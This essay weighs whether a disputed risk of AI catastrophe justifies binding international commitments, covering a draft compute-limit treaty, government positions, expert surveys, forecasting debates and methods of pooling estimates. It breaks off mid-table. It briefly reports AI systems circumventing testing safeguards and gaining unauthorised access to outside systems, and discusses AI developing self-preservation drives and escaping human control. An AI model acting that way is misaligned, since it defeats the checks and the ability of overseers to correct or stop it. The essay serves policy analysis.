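# Whether a disputed risk of AI catastrophe justifies binding international commitments

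## What the question asks

International AI governance is the attempt by states to manage the cross-border effects of artificial intelligence (AI) through shared rules and institutions. One branch deals with AI catastrophe, in which AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes the future out of human control. Some scientists, company heads and political leaders want states to accept obligations under international law to prevent this. Others think the danger is remote and the obligations would burden a useful technology. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from near zero to more than 50%.

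Governments are being asked to accept a definite burden now to prevent a harm that has never occurred and whose probability their own advisers dispute. Most safety treaties have stronger evidence behind them. A state that adopts common rules for aircraft can use decades of crash records to judge how much the rules improve safety. AI catastrophe has no such record, though there are warning signs. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by national leaders, cites AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such incidents show how AI systems can behave, but not how often that behaviour would end in disaster, and people who accept the same facts still estimate that probability very differently.

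Whether the risk "justifies" a treaty involves two questions, and their answers could differ. The first is whether signing would be prudent, given the burdens the treaty would impose and the harm it might prevent. The second is whether a government could legitimately impose those burdens on citizens and companies, many of whom reject the reason for them.

### Two meanings of "minority credence"

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The phrase "minority credence in catastrophe" can describe two different situations. A typical expert may think catastrophe is possible but less likely than not, and give it a 10% chance, for example. Or a minority of experts may think the chance is high while most think it is negligible.

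Suppose a government consults five experts who all put the chance of catastrophe at 12%. A neighbouring government consults five others, of whom four say 1% and one says 56%. Both panels average 12%. Suppose also that a treaty to halt AI development is worth signing only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%, the treaty's break-even probability. All five experts on the first panel would favour signing, but only one on the second would.

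The two cases differ in ways that a minister who looked only at the average would miss. On the divided panel somebody is badly wrong, and evidence that showed who it was would settle the decision. An agreement that produces such evidence, through inspections or shared test results, is very useful to the second government. It is less useful to the first, whose advisers already agree on the number and on what to do about it. A halt would also be politically harder for the second government, because it would be acting on a judgement that most of its experts reject.

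Real expert opinion mixes the two patterns. Suppose the five members of an expert panel put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Four of them think catastrophe is less likely than not, and the fifth disagrees. The government they advise can choose among three policies: no commitment; a monitoring agreement, under which states report incidents, test their models and admit inspectors; or a binding halt to the development of more capable systems.

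### Catastrophe, risk and deep uncertainty

Two people's probabilities are comparable only if they concern the same event. Here, "AI catastrophe" means an outcome on the scale of human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over the future, or the death of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today). An attack that blacked out a country for months would be a disaster but would fall well short of this. Many published figures use other definitions, and some refer to extinction alone. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of things going very badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is broader and vaguer. Somebody could consistently put extinction at 3% and catastrophe at 10%, so two people whose published figures differ may disagree less than the figures suggest.

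Risk in the narrow sense involves probabilities that people can estimate and agree on. A life insurer, for example, does not know which customers will die this year, but it knows fairly well how many will, and other insurers would calculate the number in much the same way. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. AI catastrophe looks much more like deep uncertainty, because experts have no common data and disagree about which kind of reasoning should produce the number. Some theorists combine the estimates anyway, while others look for ways to decide that need no agreed probability.

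### What it means to bind a state

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the main rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever the agreement is called, and requires each party to perform it in good faith. A party cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of the text as customary law.

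A political declaration creates no legal duty, though leaders who ignore one may damage their reputations or be trusted less in the next negotiation. Its advantages are that it needs no ratification vote and that governments will accept language in it that they would refuse in a treaty.

A state can leave a binding treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to withdraw on the terms the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may otherwise leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give 12 months' notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has an exit clause, requires three months' notice. Exit terms matter more than usual in a treaty about a disputed risk, because an easy exit limits the harm of having overestimated the danger but also allows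 a rival to stay in only until it is ready to race. Negotiators can reduce this problem with conditional commitments, which begin, tighten or lapse when a stated event or finding occurs.

### A scale of commitments

"Binding commitments on AI" can mean anything from a duty to fill in a form to a ban on the technology's most ambitious goal. In rough order of cost, the main candidates are these:

| Commitment | What a state accepts | Main costs |
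|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A duty to tell other states about serious AI failures | Staff time, embarrassment, some loss of secrecy |
| Mandatory testing | No release of a model until qualified evaluators have examined it | Delay, and access for outsiders to commercial secrets |
| Verified capability thresholds | Agreed action once a model shows a named dangerous ability, with inspectors to confirm the facts | Intrusive inspection, and a slowdown if a model crosses the line |
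| Limits on computing power | A ceiling on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model | Loss of better models, including harmless ones, and surveillance of chips |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | A ban on building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Loss, perhaps for decades, of whatever good such systems would do |

The five-expert panel's monitoring agreement corresponds to the first three rows, and its binding halt to the last two.

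The proposals made to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 fell mostly in the upper half of the table. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to assess and verify the abilities of the most advanced models. Campaigners want more than this. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that week's debates, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require one licence before a system is developed and another before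 it is released, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors.

Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe matters more for the demanding commitments on this scale than for the light ones. The panel member at 1% has little reason to oppose incident reporting, which imposes a small burden and would also help with lesser accidents, but may think a ban on superintelligence absurd. The benefit of a commitment matters as well as its burden. A reporting rule that prevents nothing is not worth even a small burden, and a demanding rule that removes most of the danger may be better than a light one that removes almost none. How demanding a commitment is does not determine whether it is legally binding, since states can bind themselves to a light duty or promise something drastic in a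 non-binding declaration.

### A draft treaty for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty at the demanding end of the scale. It was published in November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. By the draft's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025, though people could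 keep using existing models.

The effectiveness of such a ceiling depends on how well the parties know where the chips are. Intelligence services and police would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices to do part of the work.

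The draft would also restrict research, the provision that Scher and colleagues themselves call controversial. They include it because, on past trends, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of its previous level each year. After four years, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 81 (3<sup>4</sup>) times less, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and within a few more months it would fall below the monitoring threshold. Limits on hardware alone would work for a few years, after which governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds, eventually towards the level of ordinary consumer computers.

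The United States and China would form the initial executive council and could admit other powers. If a state stayed outside and continued the restricted work, members would first impose export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the work. The restrictions would last until research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a record of success over many years. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some of the mechanisms could serve an authoritarian government.

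Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence, but they rest the case for a treaty on a weaker premise. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify one, because the nuclear industry and other fields adopt strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely. This broadens the argument's appeal considerably, though not to everybody, since three of the five panel members put the probability of even the broader category of catastrophe below 10%, and one of them puts it a hundred times lower. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

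### Where governments stand

Governments have so far signed something much milder. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September 2026 concerns "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Exploring an institution would not commit states to creating it or following its rules. The Finnish president's office lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the day after publication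 and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

France put forward its own text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), dated 9 November. Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed it. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The language is firmer than that of the September text, and the companies' participation gives it some practical reach. It is still a political declaration, however, and any enforcement depends on each country's own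 law.

The United States opposes international control of AI. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported him saying that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. Three weeks earlier, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's account of plans to press G20 countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

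Beijing says it favours international governance under the United Nations. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026) reported its view that no nation or company can produce effective solutions alone. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). China could support a UN framework without accepting a ceiling on training, and its emphasis on development suggests that it would bargain hard over one.

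The two governments have nevertheless begun to deal with each other directly. After a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both men had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit how capable the models may become.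 In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency afterwards, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI.

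## What experts estimate and why they disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a group of specialists called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed over 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates that depend on how fast the technology advances before 2030. The median is 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI comes to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

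Each figure applies to only one scenario, so to get an overall probability, a government would have to decide how likely rapid progress is. If it chose one in four and ignored everything between the two scenarios, the result would be 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). At three in four, it would be 8%. Two advisers who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be could therefore give a minister overall figures that differ by a factor of two.

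The panel thought less severe harm was far more likely. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 70%, and members of the public at 35%. Most of those who explained their answers were thinking of cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure. They disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would ever reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, and some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules.

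### Higher and lower estimates

People who work on catastrophic risk give higher figures. In February 2026, ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question was not specific to AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and thought the future need not be bad if they did. The group is also heavily self-selected, because people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of preventing it or to be invited to the summit.

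Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a higher estimate than most other experts. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he says this figure is not precise. It reflects his view that several basic debates about AI are unresolved and will remain so until it is too late to change course. He wants developers to pause now.

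Yann LeCun is near the other end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom are deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the recent cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems on badly designed test environments. In Seoul on 12 October, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take over, and that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity.

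Other well-known figures give estimates between these two and outside that range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% for the chance of "doom", a word that people use in different senses. It lists Hinton at 10–20% and quotes him saying that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the campaign page If Anyone Builds It, includes a 2024 quote in which he puts the risk at more than 50%. A government that wanted to take Hinton's opinion into account would first have to choose which of these statements to use.

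### Estimates from 2022 and 2023

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a predecessor. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats made forecasts and argued over them in teams. Nobody could mark a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for the same event as the 2026 survey, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

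| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in 2022 gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, so these figures do not suggest that expert alarm has grown since. The comparison is weak evidence, because only 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022 and the two panels contain different people. The median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

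LeCun told Axios that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is consistent with a wide range of estimates. In 2022 the tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and of their causing extinction at 0.074%. Someone who accepted those figures could agree with LeCun and still put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, or at one in 100,000. The superforecasters thought AI catastrophe about half as likely as nuclear catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the threats to humanity.

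The most widely quoted survey dates from 2023 and covered 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes a question from the survey about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high figures. The sample therefore contained both patterns that "minority credence" can describe, a low probability given by many researchers and a high probability given by a few.

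### Worry and probability

A University College London survey appears to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, nearly two years before the results came out. Only 3.4% of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

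These answers do not show how probable the researchers think a catastrophe is, because the worry a person names also depends on how severe and how near the harm is, and on what the person works on. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing most of humanity and is certain that it will spread lies during elections. Asked for one worry, the researcher may well name the lies, because they are already happening, and would then count among the 97% who did not name existential risk. Another might put extinction at one in a thousand and name it anyway because it would be so much worse than any other harm. All five members of the expert panel, whose estimates range from 0.1% to 60%, could truthfully give the same answer to the London question.

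The 3.4% also partly reflects how the answers were categorized. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together, the five categories would come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall under several. That is still a small minority, but no single worry on the list reached 11%.

The survey does give good evidence about priorities. Existential risk is not what most AI researchers think about first, and 87% of them thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. A minister who had heard only from Irving and Hinton would have a false picture of the profession. O'Donovan and colleagues also object in principle to the 2023 survey. They argue that it treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain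 and varied their views are. The objection has some force, but anyone deciding on a costly treaty has to take some view of how likely the harm is, and asking researchers what worries them does not produce a probability.

### Wording and selection

Some of the spread among published estimates comes from differences in the questions experts were asked. In a study by two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within about five years. The 2026 expert panel's median for 2030 was far lower, at 1% even if progress is rapid, because the two used different definitions of catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the MIT study counted more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy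 or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same $100 billion threshold for a much lesser "harm event". Estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. When the 272 experts assumed that pragmatic safeguards were in place, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five.

Experts can seem to disagree about AI risk when they are discussing different time periods, even though there may be little dispute between them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but said AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks. Most of the forecasters in the table would agree with him about 2030, including those who see a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of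 the century.

Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on any of this. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of a public talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median answer was around 50% before the talk, ten times the researchers' median, and around 70% afterwards. People who knew little about the subject moved most, with nine of 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares had told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed the answers up. The 20-point shift after an hour's event suggests that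 these beliefs are not very settled, at least among newcomers.

### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of the disagreement by having 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debate 11 concerned specialists. It recruited the specialists through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. For eight weeks both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

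At the start of the study, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, though many participants said that the arguments had not caused their change of mind. The report also gives a gap of 22.7 percentage points, which is the median difference when each sceptic is paired with a concerned participant. The two final medians are 19.9 points apart. The groups were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, when estimating the chance of a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the study shows how the two camps think but not how large either camp is.

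Misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, since each could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little, because the best test participants could find that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

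The concerned and sceptical participants in 2023 disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everybody. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament had argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend the resources needed to hunt them down. Others there had answered that an AI might use biological weapons, or make the planet uninhabitable for reasons of its own, and that it would need to succeed only once. The sceptics of 2023 also had more faith in society's response than the concerned group did.

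Different starting assumptions lay behind these points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent humans led to the extinction of many large mammals, and argued that AI might do the same to people. These starting points affect how a person combines the same doubts. Suppose there are four independent uncertainties, each equally likely to turn out well or badly. The probability of catastrophe is about 6% if it requires all four to turn out badly, but about 94% if safety requires all four to turn out well. Real forecasters reason less crudely, but the concerned participants did argue that survival needs many things to go right, and the sceptics distrusted arguments for disaster that involved many steps.

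Readers of the study disagreed about what this difference showed. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with the past, for which history could offer little support. Another replied that this was probably the reason but did not help the group's case, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against such an argument. Both points are reasonable, and how much weight people give each probably depends on what they already thought. Although the sceptics' estimate was only 0.12%, many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

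### Knowledge of the arguments

Another explanation for low estimates is that many AI experts have never studied the case for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics, and found two clusters of opinion. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Those in the second see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

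The first group knew less about the safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight covers ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

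Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence is fairly thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, as it presumably did for the safety researchers in the sample. Respondents who read a short text during the survey, in some cases a warning about AI, barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain a typical machine-learning researcher's low estimate, but it does not explain the estimates of the sceptics in the 2023 debate, who had spent some 80 hours on the subject and understood their opponents' position.

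Field's results are also a reason not to sort experts into believers and unbelievers, because a person can think public alarm is excessive and still think the danger is worth working on. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements.

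### Short-range accuracy

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which allowed a first check of the forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. An AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

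Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected faster change in general, which helped their forecasts on AI but not on climate technology.

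The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks, so neither the sceptics nor the worried can claim that the better forecasters are on their side. But the superforecasters' error about AI progress is relevant to their estimates. Hadshar reports that respondents to a follow-up survey considered a scenario in which AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress should therefore raise their estimates, though by their own reckoning only to about 1%, still well short of the experts'.

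### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

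Estimates of the risk that AI will cause extinction rest on personal judgement, because forecasters have neither similar past events to extrapolate from, as insurers do, nor a theory from which to calculate the probability. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate the frequency of large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and political response. The only support a forecaster can offer for a personal judgement is a good record on other questions.

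Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show the kind of error that matters. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is the better forecaster, and G may overstate the probability of remote dangers by a factor of 10,000.

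The logarithmic score, a standard way to mark forecasts, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For an event with a true chance of 0.5%, F scores about 0.005 more than G if the event does not happen and about 0.69 less if it does, because F gave it a lower probability. On average, F scores higher by roughly 0.0015. Such events make up only 1% of the total, and the two forecasts are identical on the other 99%, so F's average advantage across all events is about 0.00002. Luck makes individual scores vary by several tenths. Its effect on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes about a hundred million forecasts to reduce that effect to the size of F's advantage. With the Brier score, another common measure, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

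Those totals assume that F and G forecast different events, so one may have had an easier set. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. The two would agree on nearly all of those questions, so an examiner could use only the ones where G says 1% and F says less, and would then need about 1,000. Larger errors would take fewer forecasts to detect. If G gave 1% to 300 events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen, while a forecaster whose 1% estimates were right would see none of 300 happen only about 5% of the time. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore hard to detect, but not impossible.

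This helps less than it might, because three years after the tournament only 38 questions of any kind had answers, far short of 1,000 questions about rare events. Passing the test would also show only skill with rare events in general, which might not extend to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe it.

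Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, since the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens but barely penalizes slight exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons for underestimation, but set them aside because the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That argument concerns legitimacy and doesn't help judge whether the figures are too high or too low. They add that if anyone's figures deserve weight, it should be the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because trained generalists do better than specialists. The later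 check of the tournament's forecasts does not support this, as it found the two groups equally accurate overall and the specialists more accurate on AI.

The most damaging reply came from a reader of the Normal Tech essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is itself a judgement about probability, with no better reference class or theory behind it than the estimates they criticise. They advise governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepted this but asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. The argument from unreliability therefore shows that a government should not treat 10%,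 or 0.1%, as a measurement, but it does not justify acting as though the figure were zero.

Forecasters also argue that people who refuse to use numbers still rely on probabilities but state them less clearly. "Negligible" may mean one in a thousand to one official and one in a million to another. Numbers also make it easier to see when people change their minds, for example if a sceptic moved from one in a million to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled attack shut down a national power grid. But figures can also mislead. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

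A second reader raised a problem that would remain even if the forecasters were highly skilled. Some people give low estimates of AI catastrophe because they expect governments to respond in time, so their estimates don't show that a response is unnecessary. Similarly, an astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for Earth might put the chance of disaster near zero because she assumed governments would deflect it, but they would still need to do so. A state deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know the probability of catastrophe with the treaty and without it, and most of the surveys asked for neither. Kestin and Soares came closest to asking for the probability without a treaty when they told their audience to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded, but everyone they asked had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

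## Combining divergent estimates into one judgement

A government that consults several experts about AI catastrophe will usually want one figure to set against the cost of a treaty. The five experts on the panel put the probability at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. An official could truthfully report these answers as 17%, 5% or 4%, depending on the formula used to pool them, or combine them into one probability. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed what was already a large literature on pooling, and no formula has proved right for every case.

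### Three ways to pool the panel

The most familiar method is the arithmetic mean, also called linear pooling, which gives 17.2% for the five answers. Their median is 5%.

The third method uses odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For n experts whose odds are o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>n</sub>, the geometric mean is

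O = (o<sub>1</sub> × o<sub>2</sub> × … × o<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O). The panel's odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000002, the fifth root of that is 0.0457, and the pooled probability is 4.4%. Statisticians also call this logarithmic pooling, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The three methods react very differently when one expert's answer changes:

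| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
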